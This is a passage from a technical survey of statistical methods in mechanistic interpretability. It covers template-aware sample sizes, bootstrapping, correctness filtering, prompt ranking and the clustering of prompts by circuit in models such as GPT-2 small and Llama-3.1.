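Suppose a connection's attribution score has a true mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.30. All the numbers in this example are invented, and they describe a much noisier connection than is typical of exact patching in GPT-2 small. With 100 independent prompts, the standard error is

$$\frac{0.30}{\sqrt{100}} = 0.03$$

If the estimate comes out at exactly 0.05, the 95% interval runs from about -0.01 to 0.11, so the researcher can't rule out zero. About 139 prompts would be enough to exclude it:

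$$N = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.30}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 139$$

Even then, about half of all samples will give an estimate below 0.05 and an interval that includes zero. The researcher needs about 283 prompts for an 80% chance of excluding zero.

Now suppose that the 100 prompts come from 10 templates, with 10 prompts each. Scores from the same template have a correlation of 0.5, which means that half of the variance comes from differences between templates. The effective number of prompts is the number of independent prompts that would give the same precision:

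$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho} = \frac{100}{1 + 9 \times 0.5} \approx 18$$

Here m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation. The standard error is now about 0.07, and the 95% interval runs from -0.09 to 0.19.

| Templates | Prompts per template | Total prompts | Effective number | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.030 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 67 | 0.037 |
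| 10 | 10 | 100 | 18 | 0.070 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 20 | 0.067 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 0.213 |

With 10 templates, going from 100 prompts to 10,000 only raises the effective number from 18 to 20. The effective number can't exceed the number of templates divided by the correlation, however many names, places and objects the researcher puts into the slots. With the same correlation, the 15 original IOI templates would be equivalent to at most 30 independent prompts, and MIB's 43 templates to at most 86.

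This calculation assumes that the researcher wants to generalise to other templates. If the claim covers only these 10, the differences between templates aren't sampling error, because the study includes all of them. The standard error falls to about 0.02, and the interval becomes 0.01 to 0.09, which excludes zero. The same 100 scores can therefore support a claim about the 10 templates but not one about indirect objects in English.

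The correlation will differ between connections, so researchers need to estimate it from their own scores. A head that reacts to a comma in some of the templates would have a high correlation, and a head that reacts to particular names would have a low one.

### A procedure for choosing and reporting the sample

The following procedure combines the bootstrap recommended by Méloux et al. with a standard method for grouped data. Méloux et al. and Nikankin et al. resampled prompts but not templates, so the template step is a proposal that these circuit studies haven't tested.

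1. Decide which templates the claim should cover, and choose the scoring method, the counterfactuals and the rule for building the circuit.
2. Run a small pilot on prompts that won't be part of the main study. Use it to estimate the standard deviation of the scores and the correlation within templates.
3. Fix the number of templates and prompts before looking at the circuit. Researchers who keep adding prompts until the circuit looks right are likely to stop at a lucky moment. Picking the tidiest prompts afterwards creates a similar bias. If the correlation is high, spend the effort on new templates instead of new names.
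4. Save the score of every connection on every prompt. Draw templates at random with replacement, and then draw prompts with replacement within each chosen template. Keep each prompt together with its counterfactual. Average the saved scores and build the circuit again. This doesn't require running the model again, so it is cheap to repeat many times. Méloux and colleagues suggest at least 100 repetitions.
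5. Report an interval for each important connection, using the middle 95% of its bootstrap averages. Don't divide by the square root of the number of repetitions.
6. Report how often each connection enters the circuit, the average overlap between circuits, and the size of the circuits. Large circuits overlap more by chance. Two random circuits that each contain 20% of the connections have a Jaccard index of about 0.11.
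7. Measure faithfulness on prompts that played no part in finding the circuit, and give an interval for that too.

An interval that excludes zero isn't enough reason to put a connection in the circuit. If none of GPT-2 small's 32,000 connections mattered, about 1,600 would still have 95% intervals that excluded zero. The frequencies in step 6 are more useful for connections near the cutoff.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8. In their bootstrap results, only subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small meets this standard, out of eight reported combinations of model and task. A circuit below 0.8 may still have a reliable core, which the frequencies would show.

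With only a few templates, the bootstrap gives a poor estimate of the variation between them. Researchers can instead leave out one template at a time and see whether the circuit changes. With a single template, they can't estimate this variation, so they should limit their claim to that template.

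## Filtering and ranking prompts by how cleanly they localise computation

Even a large sample contains prompts that the model answers wrongly and prompts on which the measured effect is faint or spread over dozens of attention heads. Researchers can filter these prompts out, or rank the prompts and study only the highest-ranked. Some studies filter by whether the model answered correctly. No published method appears to rank whole prompts by signal and noise, although work done for other purposes contains parts of such a method.

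### Keeping only the correct answers

Suppose GPT-2 small prefers "John" where the right answer is "Mary". The logit difference is negative, so patching has no correct behaviour to restore, and the heads that normally copy "Mary" may have done something else. Including this prompt lowers those heads' average scores, even if they work as described whenever the model succeeds. Yamakoshi and colleagues filtered out this kind of failure from their Winograd pairs and seem to have kept fewer than a third of the pairs.

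Keeping only correctly answered prompts also narrows what a study can claim. The resulting circuit explains how the model succeeds, but the errors may come from other components. The definition of a correct answer matters too, because two 2026 studies of GPT-2 small on IOI report very different error rates.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, 2026) generated 100,000 prompts from the 15 original templates and found 884 errors, or 0.88%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* found 61 errors in 300 prompts, or 20.3%. Zhang and colleagues compared only the logits of the two names in the sentence, so they counted the model as right whenever it gave Mary a higher logit than John. In the 300-prompt study, the model could produce any token, and its answer counted as right only if the first word was the correct name.

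This difference in scoring probably explains most of the gap. If a model continues "gave the keys to" with "the", as in "the driver", the answer is marked wrong under free generation, even if the model assigns Mary a much higher probability than John. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small assigns the right name only about half of the total probability on average, leaving the rest to other words. But neither 2026 study scored the same prompts both ways, and the two studies used different prompts. The smaller study used four sentence frames, 29 names and eight objects.

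One of those objects was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts that mentioned it and on 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). Across five random versions of the prompt set, the failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93%. This object alone doesn't explain the gap between the studies, since the failure rate on the other prompts was still more than eight times the rate Zhang and colleagues found.

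Under free generation, a correctness filter would remove nearly every prompt about keys, cutting their share of the set from 15% to about 1%. A reader told only that the researchers had kept the correct answers wouldn't notice the change. If the model's usual continuation is "the", the filter would also discard prompts on which the name-copying heads were working normally. Researchers studying the choice between two names should therefore filter by that choice, or at least state the scoring rule.

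### Circuits that are right when the model is wrong

Zhang and colleagues tested whether IOI circuits reproduce the model's errors as well as its correct answers. A circuit agrees with the model if it outputs the same name, even when that name is wrong. The table shows the results when mean activations replace everything outside the circuit.

| How researchers found the circuit | Agreement on correct answers | Agreement on errors |
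|---|---|---|
| By hand (Wang and colleagues) | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, the automatic search by Conmy and colleagues | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, which learns which connections to remove | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Choosing between the two names at random would match half of the full model's errors. The circuits do worse because they usually pick the right name when the full model picks the wrong one. The hand-mapped circuit still has a faithfulness of 0.956 by this study's measure because errors are so rare in IOI that they hardly affect the average.

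Filtering didn't cause this result, because the automatic methods searched for circuits that matched the model's output, right or wrong, on 13,000 prompts that included 135 errors. Giving errors half of the total weight in an ACDC search raised agreement on errors from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%. The rarity of errors doesn't fully explain the result either. Gemma-2 got 38% of one set of science questions wrong, and a circuit with 1% of the model's connections still matched 80.3% of the correct answers but only 54.4% of the errors.

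Some of the disagreement between circuit and model comes from prompts where the model barely prefers one answer, because a small difference between the two can then change the answer. Errors may be concentrated among these prompts. For Llama-3.1 on the science questions, one circuit matched 54.9% of the model's errors and 80.0% of its correct answers, but only 46.7% of the correct answers that were as close as the errors. A correctness filter would make this circuit look better largely by removing prompts with close answers. On IOI, however, the gap between correct answers and errors remained after Zhang and colleagues matched the prompts for closeness.

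The gap also varies with the task and the replacement values. On the docstring task, the EAP-IG circuit matched a slightly higher share of errors (69.4%) than of correct answers (65.6%). For the hand-mapped IOI circuit, using activations from individual three-name sentences instead of the mean raised agreement on errors to 40.6% and lowered agreement on correct answers to 91.2%.

Researchers can learn about the mechanism from the errors a circuit fails to reproduce. Zhang and colleagues searched for heads to add to the hand-mapped IOI circuit, counting a head separately at each position in the sentence. On 26,000 new prompts, 63 additions raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions with the same structure raised agreement on errors to 41.3% at most. Pushing the circuit's output towards the repeated name raised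 it to 20.4%, so the added heads contributed more than a general bias towards that name.

The enlarged circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original did not, and many of them depended on the object in the sentence. When Zhang and colleagues gave the added heads information from "snack" instead of the original object, the circuit favoured the correct name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they also held the outputs of the S-inhibition heads fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The object therefore seems to affect how the circuit steers attention away from the repeated name, although the IOI algorithm as written doesn't use the object. Researchers who had filtered out the errors would have had little reason to look for this effect.

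When the model is right on 99% of prompts, filtering keeps the question simple and hardly changes the average score. It matters much more for the docstring task or the science questions, where it can remove a third of the data. Zhang and colleagues recommend splitting the prompts by whether the full model is right, and reporting the circuit's agreement and the number of prompts for each group.

### Fields's measurements of attention heads

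Ranking prompts requires a score for each one, and computing that score by patching every component is slow. Fields proposed two measurements of an attention head that require only an ordinary run of the model. The work was published on a personal blog and covers one circuit in one model.

At each token, a head distributes its attention over that token and the ones before it. These weights add up to 1. Selectivity measures how far the weights are from an even spread, and susceptibility measures how easily selectivity changes:

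$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, u) = \log n - H(\pi) \qquad\qquad \chi = \frac{\text{Var}_{\pi}(\log \pi)}{(\log n)^2}$$

Here π is the head's set of attention weights over n tokens, u gives every token a weight of 1/n, and H is entropy, which is highest when the weights are equal. For susceptibility, multiplying the head's raw attention scores by a number slightly above 1 sharpens its attention. Fields shows in an earlier post that selectivity then rises at a rate equal to the variance of the raw scores, which is also the variance of log π. Dividing this variance by (log n)² adjusts it for prompt length.

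The following values are for invented patterns of attention over 15 tokens.

| Attention weights | Selectivity | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|
| Equal on all 15 tokens | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 on one token, the rest shared equally | 2.12 | 0.29 |
| All on one token | 2.71 | 0 |

The 50 IOI prompts in Fields's comparison, mentioned earlier, were sentences such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to". The 50 others had three different names, as in "After Mary and John sat down for dinner, Sarah gave a gift to". All had 15 tokens. For each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, Fields computed the average selectivity and susceptibility on both sets and took the difference. A Mann-Whitney test then checked whether 23 heads from the known circuit tended to rank above the other 121 by the size of this shift. They did, on susceptibility (p < 0.0001) as well as selectivity (p = 0.0002). (Wang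 and colleagues count 26 heads in the circuit.)

The name movers, backup name movers, negative name movers and S-inhibition heads shifted clearly, but the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads didn't. Fields attributes this to the second group tracking patterns and positions in the same way in both kinds of prompt. That explanation is hard to accept for the duplicate-token heads, which detect repeated names, because only one of the two sets of prompts contains repeated names.

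Another possible explanation is where attention was measured. The formula uses one set of weights over all 15 tokens, which suggests that Fields measured attention from the last token. All the heads that shifted act at that token, while the circuit's other heads act earlier in the sentence, where this measurement could miss them. Selectivity also doesn't depend on which token a head attends to, so a head that moved all its attention from one name to another would show no shift.

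The two prompt sets aren't perfectly matched either, since Fields's examples differ in their opening, action and object as well as in the repeated name. Fields also warns that attention becomes more selective in later layers whether or not a head belongs to the circuit. In notes for the post, Fields puts the correlation between layer and selectivity at about 0.38. The susceptibility result was also unexpected, because the prediction in the earlier post was that it would be low in both sets. Fields leaves open what susceptibility captures.

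### From scoring heads to scoring prompts

These measurements rank heads on a given set of prompts. To rank prompts instead, a researcher would have to average over heads separately for each prompt.

Ranking prompts this way requires deciding which heads to include. The 23 heads are known only because Wang and colleagues had already mapped the circuit, and a researcher who already knows the circuit has less need to rank prompts. Averaging over all 144 heads would include many that don't respond to the task. A researcher could choose the heads using one group of prompts and then rank another group, but the ranking would still favour prompts that resemble the first group.

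Each prompt would also need its own partner, because Fields compares two averages, which is enough to assess a head but not an individual prompt. For "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to", a suitable partner would replace only the second "Bob" with a third name.

Prompts of different lengths aren't directly comparable, because the highest possible selectivity is log n. A head that puts all its attention on one token would get 2.71 on a prompt of 15 tokens and 3.40 on one of 30, so longer prompts would rank higher. Dividing by log n fixes this case but not others. A head that splits its attention equally between two tokens would still get 0.74 on the shorter prompt and 0.80 on the longer one, so it is safer to use prompts of equal length.

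Finally, someone would have to show by patching that high-ranking prompts have clearer effects. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, the study with the keys prompts, shows why this step is necessary. One feature in layer 8, labelled "cryptographic keys", was active on 42 of the 61 failures and only 3 of the 239 successes, so ranking by it would have separated the two groups quite well. But when the feature was set to zero, accuracy on the keys prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. The feature had mostly identified a word in the prompt, and the failures didn't depend on it in any simple way.

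### An illustrative prompt score

Patching gives a more direct score. The one described here is only an illustration and has never been tested. It keeps signal, noise and localisation separate:

$$S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} T_k \qquad\quad N = \text{SD}(T_1, \dots, T_K) \qquad\quad L = \frac{\left(\sum_j |e_j|\right)^2}{\sum_j e_j^2}$$

For each prompt, the researcher makes K counterfactuals, for instance by replacing the repeated name in an IOI sentence with each of ten other names. The total effect T is the change in logit difference between the prompt and one counterfactual. The signal S is the mean of T over the K counterfactuals, and the noise N is its standard deviation. Each e is the effect of patching one component, averaged over the counterfactuals.

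L is the effective number of components. If three heads have effects of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, then L is 1 divided by the sum of their squares, 0.54, or about 1.9. If ten heads have effects of 0.1 each, L is 10. The effects add up to 1 in both cases, but in the first case most of the total comes from one head.

Here are four invented prompts.

| Prompt | Signal | Noise | Effective number of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
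| A | 3.0 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| B | 3.0 | 0.3 | 10 |
| C | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.9 |

Prompt A is the obvious place to start looking for important heads. Prompt B's signal is equally clear, so ranking it lower would mean preferring simple explanations. The effect on prompt C depends heavily on the replacement name, and prompt D has little effect to explain. A combined score would need weights for these properties and would hide why a prompt ranked low.

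Some of the variation counted as noise in the score may be informative. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that part of the instability across IOI prompts may come from systematic differences between templates. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) trace a circuit for each prompt from one run of the model and argue that averaging over a task hides real structure. A prompt that looks odd next to the others may belong to a different group, and discarding it would remove evidence of that group.

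Measurement error also makes a localised effect look diffuse. Suppose the heads with effects of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 are the only ones that matter, but error gives each of GPT-2 small's other 141 heads an apparent effect of 0.01 or −0.01. L rises from 1.9 to 10.5, which is higher than it would be for ten heads with equal effects and no error. Setting small effects to zero would help, but the ranking would then depend on the cutoff.

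L also depends on the comparison prompt. A counterfactual that changes only the repeated name hides the heads that detect the name's position, so the effect seems more localised than it is. Scores are comparable only if all prompts have the same kind of counterfactual and the same list of components.

The patched version takes 1,440 runs per prompt to patch 144 heads with ten counterfactuals each, or 1.44 million runs for 1,000 prompts. This is manageable for GPT-2 small, but for a large model the researcher would probably have to use gradients instead, which add their own errors.

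### What a good prompt saves

The main reason to rank prompts is that people's time is limited. This is clearest for attribution graphs, which show how features influenced each other and the output on a single prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used them on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They report satisfying insight for "about a quarter" of the prompts they tried, though they say this is difficult to quantify. When the method works, the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours, and validation can take longer. In *Circuit Oracle*, Tan, Kabir and colleagues likewise say experts need hours to get a safety-relevant insight from a graph, and they built a system of AI agents to automate the work.

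If one prompt in four works, a researcher has to try four on average to find one. A ranking that doubled the success rate would cut this to two. This helps the researcher find candidate components, and it does little harm if they then test the candidates on prompts that the ranking didn't choose.

Prompts that localise computation cleanly may also mislead researchers about the model. Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies a biased sample shaped by the limits of their tools, and present them as proof that certain mechanisms exist in certain contexts. In one, the model completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" become active before it begins the second line, which suggests that it plans the rhyme. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Either the method missed the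 features in the other poems, or the model doesn't always plan. A researcher who ranked poems by how clearly these features stood out and studied only the top few would find evidence of planning in all of them.

A graph can also be clean without being informative. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph had a strong direct connection from the earlier "Sally" to the output, so it would score very well on localisation, but it didn't explain why the model attended to "Sally" instead of another word. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) reports that missing information about attention made the graphs useless for many prompts.

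Kamath and colleagues' new method breaks a head's attention down into interactions between features at the two tokens. For the Sally prompt, the heads seem to search both for any name and for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from what these heads could attend to, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. So a prompt that was uninformative with one tool became informative with another on the same model. They don't report a new success rate, and the figure of a quarter describes the 2025 method and the prompts its developers happened to try.

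### How much of a top score is luck

Any ranking by a noisy score also favours prompts that were lucky. Suppose each prompt has a true score, and the measured score adds an independent error. Both follow a normal distribution with an average of 0. The best estimate of a prompt's true score is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{true} \mid \text{measured}] = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_e^2} \times \text{measured}$$

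where σ_t² is the variance of the true scores and σ_e² is the variance of the errors. If these are equal, the fraction is one half.

If the true scores and the measurement noise both have a variance of 1, the measured scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The top tenth of a normal distribution lies on average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so the measured scores of the top tenth of prompts average about 2.5 above the mean. Their true scores average half of that, about 1.2 above the mean. The other half is noise that won't recur in a new measurement.

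| Error variance (true variance = 1) | Average measured score of top tenth | Average true score of top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 0.8 |

As the measurement gets noisier, the selected prompts score higher but are actually worse, so high scores in the top tenth don't show that the ranking works. Scoring every prompt twice with separate counterfactuals and correlating the results is more useful. If the errors are independent, this correlation estimates the fraction in the formula. A correlation near 0.5 would mean that about half of each prompt's distance from the average is measurement noise.

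A correctness filter has a mild form of the same problem. When the model gives two names nearly equal probability, a slight change in wording can change whether the prompt passes. Among these near-ties, the filter keeps only the prompts whose wording happened to favour the right answer.

Measuring the selected prompts again corrects for those that scored well by chance, but the selection is still biased towards simple cases. Even if localisation were measured without error, the top tenth would be the prompts on which the fewest heads matter, so their average would be accurate only for that tenth.

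### Ranking on one half and measuring on the other

The standard remedy for scores that are high by chance is to choose with one part of the data and measure with another. Zhang and colleagues did this for components, choosing which heads to add before testing them on 26,000 new prompts. Applying this to a prompt ranking is a proposal, and how to split the data depends on the claim.

If the claim is about the task, the researcher can split the prompts in half, keeping all prompts from the same template together. They rank only the first half and use its best prompts to find candidate heads. They then use every prompt in the second half to score the candidates and measure the circuit's faithfulness. Some candidates will probably score lower there because they mattered only on the simplest prompts.

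If the claim is about the selected prompts themselves, the researcher should split the counterfactuals instead. With 20 replacement names for each IOI sentence, the researcher can use ten to rank the prompts and the other ten to calculate the published scores. Rerunning the model on the same pairs wouldn't help, since a fixed model gives practically the same activations each time and would reproduce the scores that were high by chance.

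Researchers who filter or rank prompts should also publish the prompts they discarded, the rule they used, and the number of prompts before and after, broken down by template, name and object. A breakdown by object would have shown that a correctness filter had reduced the keys prompts from 45 to 3. Researchers should then run the finished circuit on the discarded prompts and report the result separately. If the circuit does about as well on them, the selection did little harm, but if it does much worse, the claim should cover only the kind of prompt that was kept.

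## Separating prompts that the model handles in different ways

A prompt with unusual attribution scores may be noisy, or the model may handle it differently from the others. Researchers who average over the whole prompt set can't tell which. For example, a model might answer 80 of 100 prompts with one mechanism and 20 with another.

| Connection | Score on the 80 prompts | Score on the 20 prompts | Average over all 100 |
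|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| D | 0 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| E | 0 | 0.6 | 0.12 |

If a researcher keeps all five connections, the circuit works on every prompt, but the researcher can't tell from its faithfulness that it contains two mechanisms. Keeping only the top three loses the second mechanism. If this smaller circuit has a faithfulness of 1 on the 80 prompts and 0 on the 20, its average is 0.80, which still meets the usual target.

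A model may also handle similar factual prompts in different ways. Given "Astrid Lindgren was born in", it may answer "Sweden" because it has stored the fact or because the name sounds Swedish. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024), Saynova, Hagström and colleagues introduced PrISM, a procedure for sorting prompts into exact recall, heuristics, guesswork and generic language modelling. They applied causal tracing, the noise-based patching that Meng and colleagues used. The middle MLP layers were important for exact recall, as earlier studies had found, while late MLP layers at the last token were critical for heuristics and guesswork. When they averaged over a mixture of these groups, the result could reflect only the group with the strongest effect.

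PrISM requires researchers to know beforehand which kinds of answers to look for. The other methods in this section try to find the groups from the model's internals.

### Two tasks in one circuit

To test whether circuit discovery merges mechanisms, Rai and colleagues mixed two tasks. One was addition, such as "10 + 50 =". The other was entity binding, in which the model has to remember what is where. For example, after reading that a key is in box D and a rose is in box C, the model has to complete "Box D contains the". They used 600 prompts to find each circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, kept the top 5% of connections by EAP-IG score, and measured faithfulness on 200 new prompts from each task.

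| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | -0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit fails on the other task, but the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit made for that task. The mixed circuit mostly combines the two single-task circuits. Of its connections, 28% are in both, 15% are only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% are only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% are in neither.

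All three circuits are the same size, so the mixed one contains 43% of the arithmetic circuit's connections and still matches its score on arithmetic. The other 57% must be either unnecessary for that score or replaceable. Two circuits could therefore share fewer than half of their connections and do a task equally well.

The same thing happened for other pairs of tasks and in other models. Across ten combinations, every mixed circuit found with EAP-IG scored at least 0.46 on both of its tasks. In GPT-2 small, a circuit for continuing repeated sequences scored -0.47 on indirect object identification (IOI), worse than the floor, while a mixed circuit scored 0.63 on both tasks. The mixture didn't have to be balanced either. When IOI prompts made up 30% of the set, the circuit was 88% as faithful as one found on IOI alone, and at 40% it was equally faithful.

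Merging depends on the scoring method. With plain EAP, two of nine pairs behaved differently. The mixed circuit for arithmetic and entity binding scored 0.71 on arithmetic and 0.08 on entity binding, so it captured only one task. For entity binding and IOI, the single-task circuits already worked partly on each other's prompts, which left little to merge. Rai and colleagues conclude that merging can happen without lowering faithfulness but doesn't happen in every mixture.

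### Variants of a single task

Even prompts for a single task may include some that the model handles in different ways, so Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks. Some variants change the complexity, for example by adding a third person to an IOI sentence or listing up to eight objects and boxes. Others change the syntax or the vocabulary, for instance by replacing "Mary and John" with "Person X and Person Y".

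They found a circuit for each variant and ran it on the prompts of another variant of the same task. The shortfall in going from variant i to variant j is

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

where f is faithfulness, C is a circuit and D is a set of test prompts. The formula compares a borrowed circuit with the one made for those prompts. A transfer fails if the shortfall is larger than the variation expected from the choice of test prompts, which was typically about six percentage points.

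| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The 136 comparisons cover 66 different pairs of variants, some tested in more than one model. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Every circuit transferred on sequence completion.

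Rai and colleagues treat the seven two-way failures as their strongest evidence for different mechanisms. Three come from changing names to letters in IOI, one each in GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 7B and Llama-3.1 8B. The fourth is between two harder versions of IOI in Llama, one with three people and one with an extra sentence between the two clauses. Each of the last three is between the final position in a list of eight objects and another position.

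The names-and-letters result is the most convincing. In GPT-2 small, Rai and colleagues also patched each connection directly instead of estimating its effect with gradients. On letter prompts, the name circuit scored 0.62 and the letter circuit scored 0.90. On name prompts, the letter circuit scored 0.65 and the name circuit scored 0.94. But the two sets of prompts differ in more than vocabulary. The letter prompts end with "gave a drink to Person", so the model has to supply only the letter. It could do this by looking back at what followed "Person" earlier in the sentence, which isn't possible with ordinary IOI prompts.

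Some of the other failures are less clear, because the rule counts a borrowed circuit as worse whenever it scores lower than the native one, even if the native circuit scores above the full model's 1. In Qwen, the circuit for the third position scores 1.08 on its own prompts, and the circuit for the eighth position scores 0.96 on the same prompts. The rule counts this as a failed transfer, although 0.96 is closer to 1. If the rule measured distance from 1, this pair would no longer be a two-way failure.

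Overshooting can also make a failed transfer look successful. When Qwen's circuit for lists of eight objects runs on lists of two, it scores 1.98, almost twice the full model's effect. This counts as a successful transfer under the rule because the native circuit scores only 1.11.

One-way transfer is harder to interpret. Rai and colleagues suggest that one mechanism may include the other or that two distinct mechanisms may partly overlap, but a poor circuit could produce the same result. Qwen's circuit for lists of three objects scores only 0.41 on its own prompts. The circuits for other list lengths all score higher on those prompts, while the three-object circuit falls well short on every other length. All six pairs that include this circuit therefore transfer one way, perhaps only because the circuit is poor.

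The position of the queried object does matter, however. On prompts about the eighth object, Qwen's circuit for that position scores 0.93, while the circuit for the first position scores 0.27. Researchers who only used prompts about the first object could find a faithful circuit and not notice that it loses most of its effect at the end of the list. Rai and colleagues cite work that found three interacting mechanisms in entity binding, where researchers had previously identified a single circuit.

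### Clustering prompts before finding circuits

The variants had known labels, but researchers usually don't know where to divide their prompts. Rai and colleagues propose a method, DCD-Cluster, that groups the prompts before the usual search for a circuit.

1. Compute the attribution score of every connection on each prompt separately. For Llama-3.1 8B, this gives about a million numbers per prompt.
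2. For each prompt, mark the highest-scoring connections until they account for 99% of the total, ignoring signs. Give these connections a 1 and all others a 0.
3. Compress each list of ones and zeros to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the prompts differ most.
4. Group the prompts with k-means, an algorithm that puts each one in the cluster with the nearest centre.
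5. Find a circuit for each cluster in the usual way.

Rai and colleagues used the gap statistic to choose the number of clusters for mixtures of different tasks. This statistic compares how tight the clusters are with how tight they would be in random data.

The first test used GPT-2 small and a mix of prompts from variants of IOI and sequence completion. The method produced seven clusters, each with prompts from only one task. For the three sequence clusters, the circuits' faithfulness was high on sequence prompts and close to zero on almost all the IOI prompts. The circuits for the four IOI clusters showed the reverse. When Rai and colleagues split the same prompts at random into groups of the same sizes, each group contained both tasks, and its circuit worked on both.

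Separating IOI from sequence completion is easy, since a person could do it by reading the prompts. Separating variants of one task was a harder test. The method largely succeeded on the seven pairs of variants whose circuits didn't transfer in either direction. All the IOI prompts and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding prompts fell into clusters dominated by one variant. In four of the seven pairs, the circuits also split clearly, with each one faithful to a different variant. Random groups showed a split in two of the seven.

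For the other 129 pairs, the clusters weren't consistently better than random groups at producing circuits with separate roles. Some of these pairs may not contain distinct mechanisms, so the lack of separation isn't necessarily a mistake. Still, the method has so far worked mainly on the clearest cases.

Rai and colleagues also gave the algorithm the number of variants in those cases, which researchers working with an unlabelled prompt set wouldn't know. When the gap statistic was used to estimate the number instead, it typically gave ten clusters for sets of two or three variants.

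Random groups are a fairly easy baseline to beat. Clustering the prompts by wording alone would be a tougher comparison, since a model's attribution scores may differ just because the wording does. Some evidence suggests that the method doesn't only sort prompts by surface text. In Qwen, entity-binding prompts punctuated with commas and those with full stops were spread evenly across the clusters.

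Rai and colleagues describe the clusters as hypotheses and don't claim that each one is a mechanism. They note that the method assumes that attribution scores reflect what the model does. It also depends on choices about compression, distance and the clustering algorithm. They leave open how to assign a new prompt to a cluster and what to do with a cluster that nobody can describe.

### Tracing a circuit for each prompt

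Clustering can also start from data other than patching scores. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents ACC++, a method that traces why attention heads attend where they do on a single prompt. It needs one run of the model and no counterfactual prompts.

A head decides how much one token attends to another by comparing their vectors in the residual stream:

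$$a_{ds} = x_d^\top\, \Omega\, x_s \qquad\qquad \Omega = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

Here d is the token the head is attending from, s is the token it is attending to, and the x's are their vectors. The matrix Ω comes from the head's weights. A standard decomposition splits it into pairs of directions, u and v, with strengths σ. The score rises when the vector at d has a large value along u and the vector at s has a large value of the same sign along the matching v. The model then converts the scores for all available tokens into attention weights.

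ACC++ works backwards from the answer.

1. Start with the components that directly affect the logit of the right answer.
2. For each head among them, find the tokens to which it attends strongly.
3. Split the residual stream into the outputs of earlier components, and split each output along the head's directions. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
4. Estimate how much each signal contributes to the attention weight. Remove the largest contributors one at a time until the weight falls below a threshold, and add the removed signals to the circuit.
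5. Do the same for the heads that sent those signals, and continue until there is nothing left to trace.

On IOI, the threshold is 2.5 divided by the number of tokens available to the head, so at the fifteenth token the head's attention has to fall below about 0.17. Franco and colleagues chose the rule by looking at the distribution of attention weights and acknowledge that it is a heuristic. The method also stops at MLP layers, so it can identify a signal from an MLP layer but can't explain what caused it.

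Franco and colleagues built a balanced set of 3,000 IOI prompts, with 100 for each of the 15 original templates in each name order (in ABBA prompts, the indirect object comes first). They traced a circuit for every prompt that the model answered correctly and measured the distance between two circuits as 1 minus the Jaccard index of their signals. They then repeatedly merged the most similar groups.

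The three models produced different families of prompts:

| Model | How the circuits grouped |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Two clear families, ABBA and BABA, with little effect of the template's wording |
| Pythia 160M | Many smaller families that followed the wording, with little effect of name order |
| Gemma-2 2B | Some tendency to separate by name order, but no clean division by order or wording |

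The right way to divide IOI prompts for one model may be wrong for another. When Rai and colleagues clustered IOI prompts, the prompts split roughly by name order in GPT-2 small, but the two orders shared a cluster in Qwen and Llama.

Each family gets a representative circuit, which is the one with the smallest total distance to the others:

$$\hat c = \arg\min_{c \in F} \sum_{i \in F} d(c_i, c)$$

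F is the family and d is the distance between two circuits. The representative is always the circuit for a real prompt, so it is never a mixture that occurs on no prompt. But it ignores variation within the family.

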